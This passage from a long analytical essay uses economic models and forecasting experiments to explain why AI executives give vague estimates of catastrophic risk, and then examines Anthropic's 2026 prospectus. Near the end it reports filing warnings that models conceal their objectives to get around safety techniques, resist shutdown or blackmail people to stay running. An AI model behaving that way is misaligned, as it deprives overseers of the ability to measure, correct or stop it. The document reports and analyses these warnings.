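- One who believes 15% wants listeners to believe 12%. "Low" misses this by 1.5 points and "high" by 13.5, so the executive says "low", which is true.
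- One who believes 24% wants listeners to believe 21%. "High" misses by 4.5 points and "low" by 10.5, so the executive says "high", which is also true.
- One who believes 21% wants listeners to believe 18%. Both words miss by 7.5 points, so the executive doesn't care which to use. The boundary between the words has to be here.

Haubrich observes that coarse announcements work because they allow only big lies. The executive who believes the probability is 24% would like to tell a small lie and say "21%". But the only lie available is "low", which would lead listeners to estimate 10.5%, much lower than the executive wants.

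For any bias *b*, in percentage points, the boundary *c* is the figure at which the belief the speaker wants, *c* − *b*, is halfway between the two beliefs on offer, *c*/2 and (*c* + 30)/2. Solving for *c* gives

*c* = 15 + 2*b*

The boundary is 21 with a bias of 3 and reaches 30, the top of the scale, with a bias of 7.5. Every executive then says "low", so listeners learn nothing from the word. Smaller biases allow more words. The table shows the most detailed set of messages that listeners could believe.

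| Bias, in points | Credible messages |
|---|---|
| 0 | Any exact figure |
| 1.25 | "Low" (0–15%), "medium" (15–25%), "high" (25–30%) |
| 3 | "Low" (0–21%), "high" (21–30%) |
| 6 | "Low" (0–27%), "high" (27–30%) |
| 7.5 or more | None |

Reassuring words cover a wider range than alarming ones because listeners expect the speaker to play down the risk and have little reason to doubt an admission. With a bias of 3, "low" spans 21 points and "high" only 9. An executive who concedes that the risk is high therefore tells listeners more than one who says it is "very low".

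In this model, the vagueness doesn't mislead listeners on average. They hear "low" 70% of the time and "high" 30% of the time, so their average belief is 0.7 × 10.5 + 0.3 × 25.5 = 15%, which matches the true average. The speaker would be better off if some device forced executives to tell the truth. The speaker's loss, measured as the average squared gap between the belief the speaker wants and the belief listeners form, is 84 if listeners learn nothing, 36.75 with two words, and 9 if they always learn the exact figure. Executives in this position are vague because listeners wouldn't believe a precise figure from them, and both sides are worse off as a result.

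### When even coarse answers fail

The model permits only two words, but real executives can also say "fairly low", "low but not trivial" or "5% to 12%". Haubrich reports a 1994 objection by the economist Conlon that the arrangement breaks down if small changes in wording produce only small changes in belief. The executive who believes 24% could then say "highish", listeners would learn to correct for it, and the spiral would start again. The arrangement works only if listeners react drastically to unexpected wording, for instance by assuming the worst. A podcast audience seems unlikely to do this, since people interpret probability phrases through broad, overlapping curves. Haubrich adds that a similar problem can arise when many listeners have different preferences.

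A more basic condition is that the speaker wants listeners' beliefs to follow the truth to some extent. In the Stanford lecture slides *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 9*, Smith proves that a speaker who always wants the listener's belief to be as high as possible cannot convey any information. If one message led to a higher belief than another, every such speaker would send it. The same reasoning applies if every executive wants the public to believe 2%, whatever the truth. They would all choose the phrase that brought listeners closest to 2%, so listeners would learn nothing from it.

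If executives care only about keeping public worry within a band that is safe for them, listeners will struggle to learn their private estimates from what they say, because the band is the same whether they believe 0.1% or 20%. "Very low" is informative only if an executive with a higher estimate would want the public to be more worried. This is plausible, since executives would die in the catastrophe too and may want governments to prepare for it.

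Speaking to several audiences at once can make a statement more credible. Smith describes a 1994 model by Gigler in which a manager has private information about demand for the company's product. The manager always wants investors to think demand is strong, so that they will pay more for the shares, and competitors to think it is weak, so that they will produce less. Neither group would believe a private message. But when both hear the same statement, an exaggeration that impresses investors also attracts competition, so both groups can believe the statement if it is coarse. An AI executive on a podcast similarly speaks to investors and safety researchers at once. If "very low" reassures the investors but annoys the researchers, it may deserve more trust than the same words in a private meeting with investors.

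### Central bankers and experts

Central banks faced questions about their vagueness long before AI companies did. Stein's *Cheap Talk and the Fed* (1989) used Sobel and Crawford's theory to explain why the US Federal Reserve gave ranges for its goals. The Fed would like to manipulate people's expectations (to bring down unemployment, in Haubrich's account), so people could believe a range but not an exact statement.

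Stein's ranges are credible because there are only a few of them and their midpoints are far apart, so a speaker who names the wrong one is telling a big lie. Amodei's "10% to 25%" doesn't come from such a set. He could have said "8% to 20%" and hardly anyone would have reacted differently. Stein's model also covers only a single announcement, whereas executives answer the question year after year. According to Haubrich, though, Stein thought that repetition would change the result only under very strong assumptions.

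In *Reputation for Confidence*, Gati and Handlan (2025) model a central bank that is unsure of its own forecasts and a public that may misjudge how unsure it is. If the public overestimates the bank's confidence, it will presumably read too much into a precise forecast, so the bank deliberately makes its forecast less precise. The bank speaks more precisely when it is more confident, or when the public thinks it is less confident. Gati and Handlan compared internal Fed documents with newspapers and found the Fed's communication largely consistent with this, though the Fed reacted less to its reputation than the model implied.

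Many people presumably assume that Sam Altman, as head of OpenAI, knows more about the odds of extinction than anyone can know. If he gave a figure, they might mistake his guess for a finding. That would give him a reason to be vague even if he had no interest in making the risk look smaller, and his vagueness would be both deliberate and fairly honest.

Experts may also be vague because they want to look well informed. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) studies an expert who receives some private evidence, makes a statement, and cares only about how accurate people think the evidence was once they see what happened. Honesty is usually not in such an expert's interest.

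Suppose the public puts the chance of a major AI disaster this decade at 5%. An expert examines the evidence and finds either a warning or an all-clear, which turns out to be correct 70% of the time. If the expert finds a warning, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a disaster:

(0.05 × 0.7) / (0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.3) = 0.035 / 0.32 ≈ 11%

The risk has more than doubled, but an expert who predicts a disaster still has an 89% chance of looking wrong. An expert who cares only about reputation will therefore predict no disaster whatever the evidence, and the public learns nothing. In this simple version, experts report honestly only if their evidence is at least as reliable as the public is confident that there will be no disaster, which here means being right at least 95% of the time.

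Ottaviani and Sørensen found that an expert can almost never be fully honest when the evidence comes in degrees. The expert's statements are coarser than the evidence, and in their main examples the expert wants to lean towards what people already expect, because listeners may dismiss an extreme prediction as based on bad information. In an earlier version of the work, *Professional Advice* (1999), they concluded that the expert can send at most two messages, which convey the direction of the evidence but not its strength. Altman's "big enough to take seriously" is a statement of this kind.

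Experts will instead want to exaggerate if they know how good they are and listeners expect them to state their full opinion rather than just the evidence, because better experts tend to hold more extreme beliefs. This might describe some commentators with a P(doom) close to 0% or 100% better than it describes company executives, who mostly avoid both extremes.

The model applies only if people can observe the outcome. Since nobody could observe extinction, the incentive to reassure is stronger than in the example, as it is with Brier scores. But smaller events do affect reputations. After the Hugging Face breach, an executive who had called loss of control a fantasy would look badly informed. Altman told Fortune that the incident had put OpenAI "in a different league" and that no company had solved alignment. But he also said that OpenAI's current flagship model was not an existential threat.

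### Why silence should be bad news

Listeners may draw their own conclusions when a speaker refuses to answer. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that listeners should assume the worst. Their theory applies to speakers who can keep quiet but can't lie, such as a company with audited accounts.

Suppose again that estimates run evenly from 0% to 30%, that every executive has one, and that each wants the public to believe as low a figure as possible. At first only those at 3% or below reveal their estimates. Listeners then know that the silent executives are between 3% and 30%, and assume the average, 16.5%. An executive at 10% will therefore speak to avoid being taken for 16.5%, and so will everyone else below 16.5%. Those still silent are between 16.5% and 30%, so listeners now assume about 23%. Executives below that figure then speak too, and this continues until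 only someone at 30% has nothing to gain from speaking. Economists call this unravelling. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrates it with students deciding whether to reveal their grades.

Menin's displeasure at the New York City Council, when the companies gave her no numbers, follows this reasoning.

### When listeners excuse it

The conclusion changes if the speaker might not have an estimate to reveal. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without affecting the company's future earnings. His explanation was that investors can't be sure a manager has the information, and a manager without it can't prove that he lacks it. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed the idea in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*.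 Because investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no information, managers with bad news can stay silent without giving it away.

Suppose now that half of all executives have no estimate, and that listeners assume 15%, the average, for anyone they know to be ignorant. As a first guess, say the informed executives keep quiet above 20%. The silent group then consists of the ignorant half and a third of the informed half, whose estimates average 25%. Listeners who hear nothing will assume

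(0.5 × 15 + 0.167 × 25) / 0.667 = 17.5%

An executive at 19% would rather have people believe 17.5%, so he or she will also keep quiet, and the boundary must be lower than 20%. It settles where an executive is indifferent between speaking and staying silent, at about 17.6%. Executives with higher figures withhold them, and their estimates average 23.8%:

(0.5 × 15 + 0.207 × 23.8) / 0.707 ≈ 17.6%

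About 41% of the executives who have an estimate keep it to themselves. Of all the silent executives, 71% have no estimate and 29% are hiding a high one. Listeners treat both groups alike, so they judge those without an estimate too harshly and those hiding one too leniently.

The more likely it is that an executive has no estimate, the less silence costs:

| Chance that the speaker has no estimate | What listeners assume from silence, and the figure above which speakers withhold |
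|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 1% | 27.3% |
| 10% | 22.8% |
| 50% | 17.6% |
| 90% | 15.4% |

The figures depend on the invented scale. If listeners thought estimates ran from 0% to 3% instead, the boundary in the 50% case would be 1.76%, and 41% of informed executives would still withhold their estimates. But silence always makes listeners more pessimistic, because the only executives who hide their estimates are those with bad news.

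Altman told Fortune that he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate, and the table suggests one reason to say so. If the claim persuades listeners that the chance of a speaker having no estimate is 90% rather than 10%, they will assume a silent speaker's probability of catastrophe is 15.4% instead of 22.8%. Altman benefits if people believe the claim, whether or not it is true. Hinton, who has no company to protect, says much the same thing, so it may well be true.

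Someone who certainly has an estimate may also do better to stay silent if giving it would harm them, as in a 1983 model by Verrecchia that Smith describes. If naming any figure, even a mild one, brings headlines that hurt the speaker as much as a 3-point rise in the estimate listeners assume, executives above 24% will keep quiet. Listeners will then assume an average of 27%, so an executive at exactly 24% loses 3 points either way, through the headlines or through the higher assumed estimate. But according to *No news is good news*, silence can reassure investors who expect litigation risk to force bad news out.

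### When the speaker can't tell who is listening

Those models assume that a lower figure always pleases the audience more, so they leave out the lower edge of the safe band. In *Silence is Safest*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Philip Bond and Yao Zeng drop that assumption and consider a speaker who doesn't know what the audience wants to hear. For example, a politician deciding whether to publish old tax returns may not know if voters would prefer a high income, which suggests success, or a low one, which excuses a small tax bill.

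This stops unravelling only if the speaker also dislikes risk. Suppose an AI executive is equally likely to face an investor, whose approval is 30 minus the stated figure, or a safety researcher, whose approval equals the stated figure. If the executive says "2%", they get 28 from the investor or 2 from the researcher. If they say "15%", they get 15 from either. The average is 15 in both cases, but saying "2%" is riskier.

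If the silent executives are evenly divided between very low and very high figures, both listeners will assume that a silent executive's estimate is about 15%. Suppose they also deduct 3 points for silence because they dislike not being told. Silence then earns a certain 12. An executive with an extreme estimate, such as 2% or 28%, will stay silent and take the 12 if they dislike risk enough, but one with a middling estimate of 15% will state it and get 15.

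This comes closer to the safe band than Dye's model does, because a figure can be embarrassing for being too high or too low. It also makes a refusal much harder to interpret, since an executive who won't answer may be hiding 25% from investors or 0.01% from safety researchers.

### How well the models fit AI executives

The disclosure models and Bond and Zeng's model both assume that anyone who reveals a figure reveals the true one. Smith mentions audits and the threat of lawsuits as things that might guarantee this. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theories of direct communication into those in which people can withhold information but not lie, and "cheap talk" theories, following Sobel and Crawford, in which lying carries no direct penalty. P(doom) fits more naturally in the second group, because no auditor can certify an opinion about human extinction. An executive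 who privately believes 25% could say "2%".

An executive who declines to answer may therefore be trying to avoid lying. Colleagues may have heard the executive's real figure, old messages may contain it, or the executive may think lying is wrong. For such a person, Dye's assumption that people withhold but don't lie is fairly realistic. His other main assumption, that a person may have nothing worthwhile to disclose, may suit AI better than finance. Smith doubts that a firm could have no worthwhile information about its own earnings, but it is easy to believe that a chief executive has no worthwhile estimate of P(doom).

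The models fit Altman's "very low" less well. In them, a speaker either gives the exact figure or stays silent, and his answer was somewhere in between. By his own account the probability was also low, which is good news he should have wanted to reveal in full. An executive who believed it was 0.5% would gain by saying so if listeners would otherwise assume a higher figure. Perhaps Altman had no figure, or had one higher than "very low" suggests, or worried that a tiny number would look careless.

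Amodei is harder to explain with Dye's model. With the numbers in the worked example, any executive whose estimate is above 17.6% keeps quiet. The midpoint of Amodei's 2023 range, 17.5%, is almost exactly at that cutoff, but the 25% he gave Axios in 2025 is far above it. The model implies that he should have said nothing and let people assume a lower number.

Companies break this rule too. Smith notes that managers often disclose bad news, and that a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma found that voluntary disclosure models couldn't explain how often they do it. Managers may reveal bad news because it gains them a reputation for being forthcoming, a possibility Beyer and Dye modelled in 2012. Such a reputation might help Amodei when he tells a regulator that a new model is safe enough to release, but if he were trying to build one, he presumably would not have avoided the question in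 November 2024.

The answers Amodei can safely give may also differ from Altman's. Anthropic presents itself as the careful company, and some of its researchers, including Hubinger, consider the danger very large. They might find an answer of 1% careless, while people who think a careful developer makes the outcome safer might not condemn the company over an answer of 25%. If so, Amodei's range was as safe for him as "very low" was for Altman. This explanation is a little too convenient, because one could invent a set of safe answers to fit anything an executive says. It is more persuasive for Altman, who has publicly said which figures he considers unacceptable.

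Amodei might instead want people to overestimate the risk, perhaps so that governments restrain his competitors or investors think the technology is extremely powerful. In Sobel and Crawford's model, reversing the 3-point bias moves the boundary between "low" and "high" from 21% down to 9%. "High" then covers everything from 9% to 30%, so listeners who hear it should believe 19.5% rather than 25.5%. How much his warning should worry people therefore depends on which way they think he is biased.

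His behaviour in September 2026 doesn't settle this. He called for companies to slow down their work on more capable models while Anthropic was preparing to market its shares to the public as early as mid-October, according to Prothom Alo. If talk of danger frightens investors, he chose a bad time for it, which suggests that he meant it. But if it impresses them, he had a financial reason to say it then. Zuckerberg and Huang, who also have a lot of stock to promote, don't seem to think such talk is good for business, since both opposed the calls for a slowdown.

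Amodei may also have said 25% because he believes it and thinks people ought to know. In the models, speakers care only about what listeners end up believing, which leaves out anyone who feels obliged to give a warning. Sincerity would explain why he named a high figure with no obvious reward for doing so, but not why he gave no deadline, or why he refused to answer the question one year and answered it the next.

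## Evidence from other fields on who chooses vagueness and whether it protects them

The economic models imply that people with something to lose will be vaguer about bad news than about good news. Company earnings forecasts are a good test of this because managers issue thousands of them, choose how precise to make them, and later have to publish the actual earnings. A manager can forecast "$1.20 a share", "between $1.10 and $1.30" or "a difficult quarter".

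### Earnings forecasts and share trades

*Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad-News* (Skinner, 1994) examined the earnings news that a random sample of 93 companies on the NASDAQ stock exchange volunteered between 1981 and 1990. On average, they volunteered news only about once for every ten quarterly earnings announcements. Companies with good news tended to give a figure or a range for the whole year's earnings per share, while those with bad news tended to describe the current quarter in words.

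Managers trying to soften bad news would produce the pattern Skinner found, but so might managers who simply don't know how much worse their business will get. On the other hand, the current quarter should be easier to forecast than the whole year, so one might have expected more numbers in the bad news.

A better test is whether managers become more or less precise when their incentives change. *Managerial Incentives and Management Forecast Precision* (Cheng, Luo and Yue, 2013) uses managers' trades in their own companies' shares to test this. It covers 10,799 earnings forecasts from 1999 to 2006 and measures precision by the width of the forecast range, counting a single figure as zero width. Precise forecasts move share prices more than vague ones, so a manager who is about to sell shares would want good news to be precise and bad news to be vague. A manager who is about to buy would want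 the opposite, to get a lower price.

Compared with forecasts at other times, the forecasts before these trades differed as the incentives would predict:

| | Good news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Before managers sell | More precise | Less precise |
| Before managers buy | Less precise | More precise |

Ignorance can't easily explain the bottom row. If a manager is vague about bad news only because she can't tell how bad it is, she has no reason to become more precise when she is about to buy shares. Cheng and colleagues also controlled for how uncertain the managers' information was, and checked that the precision of the forecasts wasn't causing the trades.

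The managers' trades affected the precision of their earnings forecasts more when the managers had a reason to be vague than when they had a reason to be precise. The researchers had expected this, because a narrow range is more likely to miss the actual earnings and embarrass the manager. The effect was also weaker at companies with many institutional investors, who demand clearer information, and stronger where investors found it hard to judge how much the managers knew.

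P(doom) is an extreme case of that last condition, since nobody outside an AI company can tell how good an executive's information about extinction is. If the pattern carries over, AI executives should often be strategically vague. But the managers in this study were about to make a trade and knew which way they wanted the price to move. AI executives have a less clear interest in a low P(doom), as Amodei's 25% suggests.

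### Vagueness in place of lies

Share trades can't show what managers would have said if they couldn't be vague. In *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth*, Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2010) studied what people do when they can't be vague by running a laboratory game with and without vague messages. Their 96 participants at Tilburg University, mostly economics and business students, played 21 rounds in pairs, changing partners each round.

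In each round, a leader and then a follower decided whether to contribute to a joint project. Only the leader knew whether the project was worthless, middling or good. Players gain by contributing to a good project but not to a worthless one. If the project is middling, each player earns 90 points when both contribute and 40 when neither does, but a follower who lets the leader contribute alone earns 100. The leader therefore wants the follower to believe that a middling project may be good.

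Some leaders could send only exact messages, such as "the value is middling" (the real messages used numbers). A second group could also name several values or send a blank message, and a third group sent no messages. The table shows what leaders said about middling projects.

| Leader's message | Only exact messages allowed | Vague messages allowed |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" (a lie) | 63% | 28% |
| "Worthless" (a lie) | 8% | 4% |
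| "Middling" (the exact truth) | 28% | 28% |
| "Middling or good" | not available | 12% |
| Blank | not available | 18% |
| Other vague messages | not available | 10% |

Vague messages mostly replaced lies. Leaders told the exact truth 28% of the time in both versions, but they falsely claimed that a project was good less than half as often when they could be vague.

If executives behave like these students, forcing them to give a number would lead some of those who now say "very low" or "I don't know" to give a false one, which would probably mislead the public more than their vague answers do. But the students had an excuse that executives may lack, because a lie that persuaded the follower to contribute left both players better off than if neither had contributed. The students also weren't under oath, unlike the witnesses at the New York City Council.

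Followers had good reason to distrust the vague messages. Leaders with a good project explicitly said it was good about 78% of the time, so a leader who said only "middling or good" probably didn't have a good one. When a leader sent that message and contributed, the chance that the project was good was only 7%. Followers still contributed 71% of the time, and 79% of the time after a blank message. Neither rate differed significantly from the 87% after the leader claimed a good project.

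So the vagueness worked, though perhaps only because followers faced with eight possible messages ignored the words and copied the leader's decision. They also contributed 74% of the time when a leader contributed but admitted that the project was middling, compared with 33% when leaders could send only exact messages. These percentages are rough, because players mixed only within groups of eight and each version had just four groups.

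*What happens in vagueness* describes a game in which the speaker has to worry about a second listener. A "schemer" could team up with an accomplice to take money from a third player, sometimes while a "cop" was watching. Schemers were more likely to send the accomplice the vague message "Some things are better left unsaid" when the cop was watching, and this message usually persuaded the accomplice to join in. In a second experiment, schemers wrote their own messages, which were also vaguer when the cop was watching.

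Vague words can therefore inform one audience while giving another little to use against the speaker. An executive can find this useful without scheming. Safety researchers who hear Altman call the risk "big enough to take seriously" may understand that he shares some of their worry, while a hostile lawyer has no figure to quote.

### How listeners treat ranges and silence

People who refuse to lie can still choose the most flattering range that contains the truth. Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021), in *Spin Doctors*, tested whether this misleads listeners in an experiment with 158 people in Munich. In each of 15 rounds, a sender learned a random number from 0 to 5 and could send a message about it to a receiver, who then guessed it. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. In one version, senders could give any range that included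 the true number, while in the other they had to give the exact number or stay silent.

A sender whose number is 2 does best to say "between 2 and 5". A sceptical receiver will reason that anyone with a 3 would have said "between 3 and 5", and will guess 2. A trusting receiver will guess the middle of the range, 3.5. The most common messages were almost exactly the ones this reasoning predicts, and receivers' guesses clustered at the bottom and the middle of the range. The researchers classified 57% of receivers as sophisticated and the rest as naive. On average, receivers guessed that the true number was about 25% of the way up the range, but it was 13%.

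Silence also misled receivers. When senders had to be exact or silent, those with a 0 or 1 almost never revealed their number, while those with a 3, 4 or 5 revealed it more than 80% of the time. Silent senders' numbers averaged about 1.25, but receivers guessed about 1.65. Deversi and colleagues based this version on an experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), which also found that some senders stay silent and some receivers trust them too much. Many people evidently aren't as suspicious of silence as the theory of unravelling assumes.

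But fooling some receivers did not make the average sender much better off. The average guess was 2.85 when senders could use ranges and 2.66 when they couldn't, and chance could explain the difference. Only senders who used the best strategy clearly gained from being able to use ranges, with average guesses of 3.40 against 2.87. Receivers also became more sophisticated over the 15 rounds, because they saw the true number after each one. The public will never see an executive's true P(doom), so it can't learn from its mistakes in the same way.

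The experiment also suggests a way to interpret executives' ranges. Someone who believes the probability is 10%, wants to reassure people and won't lie would say "0% to 10%", since a trusting listener will then assume 5%. Benjamin Mann of Anthropic gave this range in 2025, though someone who honestly couldn't narrow it down would have given it too. Amodei's "10% to 25%" would be a poor attempt at either reassurance or alarm, because he could have extended it down to zero to reassure people or up to 100% to alarm them. This is some evidence that he meant what he said, but it is weak because an absurdly wide range makes a public figure look ignorant, a risk the senders in Munich did not face.

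### Words that excuse the speaker

In these games, the speaker knows the truth and decides how much of it to reveal, but vague words may also help people mislead themselves. Piercey (2009), in *Motivated reasoning and verbal vs. numerical probability assessment*, studied accounting judgments, in which people often want to reach a particular conclusion. For example, an auditor who wants a client to be financially healthy can describe the chance of bankruptcy as "somewhat possible" or as "15%".

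Piercey predicted that people's verbal assessments would be more biased than numerical ones towards the conclusion they preferred, but that people would consider them easier to justify. An experiment supported both predictions. Words are easier to justify because the speaker can redefine them if things go badly. Unlike "15%", "somewhat possible" is loose enough that an auditor whose client goes bankrupt can say it meant a serious risk and still sound consistent.

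An AI executive could therefore say "very low" without intending to mislead anyone. Someone who has spent years building a technology has strong reasons to hope it is safe, and may settle on a reassuring phrase that feels defensible without checking what number it stands for. This falls between strategic vagueness and honest imprecision, because the speaker is sincere but hope has biased the answer. If Piercey's result applies to AI, writing down a number might help executives judge the risk more soberly, even if they never published it.

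### When the "unlikely" event happens

Being able to redefine a phrase protects a speaker only if listeners accept the new definition. *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, by Jenkins, Harris and Lark, reports three experiments on what happens to experts' credibility when an event they called unlikely occurs.

In the first experiment, 291 people read a volcanologist's forecast about whether lava would travel 3.5 kilometres, far enough to reach a capital city. The forecast called this "unlikely", a "20% likelihood", or both. Participants rated how much they trusted the volcanologist and how knowledgeable the volcanologist seemed. They then learned that the lava had travelled that far, and gave both ratings again.

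The expert lost credibility in every version, most after saying "unlikely" and least after saying "20% likelihood", although "unlikely" is often taken to mean about 20%. Participants also thought the verbal forecast was the least correct. Credibility fell significantly further with "unlikely (20% likelihood)" than with the number alone. Putting the number first, as in "20% likelihood (unlikely)", worked better, and participants rated this forecast as more correct than "unlikely" on its own.

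The second experiment, with 243 people, used a flood and a forest fire and added a range, "10–30% likelihood". Predictions using the word again lost the most credibility, with no detectable difference between the range and the single number. In the third, with 246 people, Jenkins and colleagues compared "20%", "15–25%" and "10–30%" and again found no significant differences in lost credibility.

Amodei's habit of giving a range therefore looks about as safe for him as giving a single number, and safer than saying "very low", if something he has called improbable happens and people survive to judge him. Ranges may even be safer than single numbers. Jenkins and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Dieckmann and others about a terrorist attack that happened after a forecast had suggested it wouldn't. Participants blamed the forecaster less, and found them more credible, if the forecast had given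 a range instead of a single percentage. However, a 2011 study by Du and three co-authors, which Jenkins and colleagues also cite, found that people preferred narrow ranges to wide ones. That counts against Jan Leike's "more than 10 percent and less than 90 percent".

Before participants learned the outcome, using words instead of numbers had no consistent effect on the experts' credibility in any of the three experiments. Jenkins and colleagues also describe two medical studies in which people responded better to numbers. In one, people trusted a physician more when the risk was given as a number. In the other, people were more willing to take a medicine when they saw the chance of side effects as a number, apparently because descriptions without numbers made the risk seem greater. An executive who avoids numbers so as not to frighten people might therefore frighten them more.

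The penalty for "unlikely" may not matter much in practice. In the first experiment, the format of the forecast had no detectable effect on whether participants would evacuate the city the next time. In the second, participants were willing to pay more for home insurance after the disaster, but the increase was similar whether the expert had used a word, a number or a range. An executive who cares mainly about what governments and customers do might not mind being rated as less expert.

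The penalty is probably due to directionality. "Unlikely" makes people think about the lava stopping short, so they are more surprised when it doesn't. In earlier experiments that Jenkins and colleagues cite, people looked at a chart of possible outcomes and completed a sentence such as "It is unlikely that the floodwater will extend __ km". They tended to choose a distance beyond any on the chart, as if "unlikely" meant that something would never happen. This seems to conflict with the climate studies, in which people took "very unlikely" to mean a higher probability than scientists intended. Perhaps people interpret the phrase differently when they choose the outcome themselves.

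Jenkins and Harris (2020), in *Maintaining credibility when communicating uncertainty*, tested the directionality explanation in two more experiments. Experts seemed less credible and less correct when the direction of their phrase clashed with the outcome, whether or not the outcome was surprising. In an earlier poster on the work, Jenkins and Harris (2018) reported that a clash made forecasts seem less correct at both high and low probabilities, with a larger effect at high ones.

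"Not zero" probably draws attention to the possibility of disaster. If so, an executive who had said it would be safer after a disaster than one who had said "very low". If an AI system caused a terrible accident, Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind could point out that she had said the odds of catastrophe were not zero, while Altman would find it harder to defend "very low".

### When nothing happens

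Collins and Mandel, in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, compared words and numbers again in two experiments that included forecasts that turned out to be right. When a low-probability event happened, the forecaster who had used numbers was more credible, as in the earlier work. When it didn't happen, which is the usual outcome, the forecaster who had used words was more credible. For high-probability forecasts, the format made no difference.

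People can only judge Altman's "very low" probability of human extinction while humanity survives, so the phrase will seem a little more accurate each year. A figure of 10% may start to look like a false alarm, although survival is only weak evidence against it. So although the experiments on lava and floods seem to show that vagueness backfires, they suggest the opposite for extinction.

Collins and Mandel also found that words convey an implicit recommendation more clearly than they convey a probability, while numbers do the reverse. Listeners who hear that the risk of extinction is "very low" can infer that they needn't worry much, but not how probable extinction is. Vague words therefore suit a speaker who wants to influence what people do without defending an estimate.

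The information that listeners lose can be important even when it seems small by the usual measure of accuracy. On Kent's scale, "almost certainly not" covers probabilities from 2% to 12%. Suppose the true probability of some event is 2%, an analyst reports it with this phrase, and the reader assumes the middle of the range, 7%. The reader's expected Brier score will be worse by only

(0.07 − 0.02)² = 0.0025

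which hardly matters for a forecast of rain. If the event is human extinction, though, the same 5 percentage points amount to 400 million expected deaths.

The possibility of disasters short of extinction makes "very low" a riskier choice. If an AI-assisted attack killed 10,000 people, it would not show that Altman was wrong about extinction, but many people would probably remember only that he had called the danger from AI "very low". They would then judge him as participants judged the volcanologist who said "unlikely", and perhaps more harshly, because Altman sells the technology he was assessing. The delay might help him, since participants learned the outcome within minutes of the forecast, while an executive's phrase may be years old by the time of an accident. A phrase is also harder for journalists to remember and repeat than a number such as Amodei's 25%.

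An executive who cares only about reputation should therefore choose words partly according to which disasters seem likely. "Very low" will probably serve the speaker best if the coming years are quiet, but a number, a range or even "not zero" would be safer if a serious accident is likely. An executive who privately expects such an accident and still says "very low" risks their credibility.

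## How companies word catastrophic risk in filings and safety reports

An executive can decline to give odds of catastrophe on a podcast, but a company that wants to sell shares to the American public has to describe its risks in writing, and investors can sue if the description misleads them. The prospectus in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October 2026, and its risk section runs to more than 90 pages.

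### What Anthropic told investors

ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the sentence in the filing's risk section that comes closest to a P(doom). Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised both within our organization" and by outside researchers, regulators and others that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if companies build and run it without appropriate safeguards, oversight and security.

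Amodei had been more forthcoming in speech. In September 2025, he gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" and explained that he meant outcomes such as destabilised societies, existential threats and severe misuse, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

| | Amodei, September 2025 | Prospectus, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Things going "really, really badly" | "Catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
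| Deadline | None | None |
| Conditions | None | Inadequate safeguards, oversight or security |
| Probability | 25% | "Could" |
| Whose view | His own | People inside and outside Anthropic |

The sentence in the prospectus reports that people have concerns, which was already true when Anthropic filed it, so no future event could show it to be false. Like the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, it is compatible with almost any probability. None of the other warnings that journalists quoted from the risk section contains a probability either. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, took a probability from elsewhere, setting Amodei's 10% to 25% beside the company's wording.

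Anthropic gave investors estimates of other uncertain quantities. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that in an amendment of 2 November the company put its signed purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, mostly for computing. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* notes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments under arrangements with no fixed price. Anthropic could work out that range from contracts, but it has nothing comparable for estimating the odds of extinction.

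The prospectus contains a reason to distrust any such figure. Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result".

Read alone, the condition in the existential-risk sentence is fairly reassuring, since a reader may assume that a careful company has appropriate safeguards. But elsewhere in the prospectus, Anthropic concedes that its safeguards are incomplete and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". The two passages together are a stronger warning than either is alone.

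### Did Anthropic play down the danger?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, published a close reading of Anthropic's prospectus two days after its release. He complained that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering. He thought that Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible, and that it played down the danger "quite a lot".

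He is right about the existential-risk sentence. "Concerns have been raised" leaves open whether Anthropic shares the concerns, whereas Hubinger had given his own estimate of more than 10%. But Anthropic gives other warnings in its own voice, and they are alarming even without the word "extinction". It states that "there is a risk" of autonomous systems taking harmful actions "independently and at scale without human intervention". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports warnings that models could resist being shut down or blackmail people to stay in operation.

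Mowshowitz also thought Anthropic understated how much it would sacrifice for safety. As he reads the prospectus, the company will let in outside evaluators even if its rivals don't, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. The company also expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to speed up its own research. Amodei sounded firmer on 19 November, the day the shares began trading. In a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he promised to pace training and deployment for "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the systems are safe. He made this promise after investors had already bought the shares, and he didn't say what evidence would make him confident.

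Mowshowitz jokes in the newsletter that Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically if AI kills everyone, which suggests a more innocent reason for the emphasis. An investor choosing between the two can ignore extinction. A catastrophe that investors survive matters much more to them, because it could bring lawsuits, new regulation and a collapse in sales. Anthropic discusses such catastrophes at length. It warns, for instance, that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and that an accident at another company could still damage its business.

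### SpaceX and OpenAI

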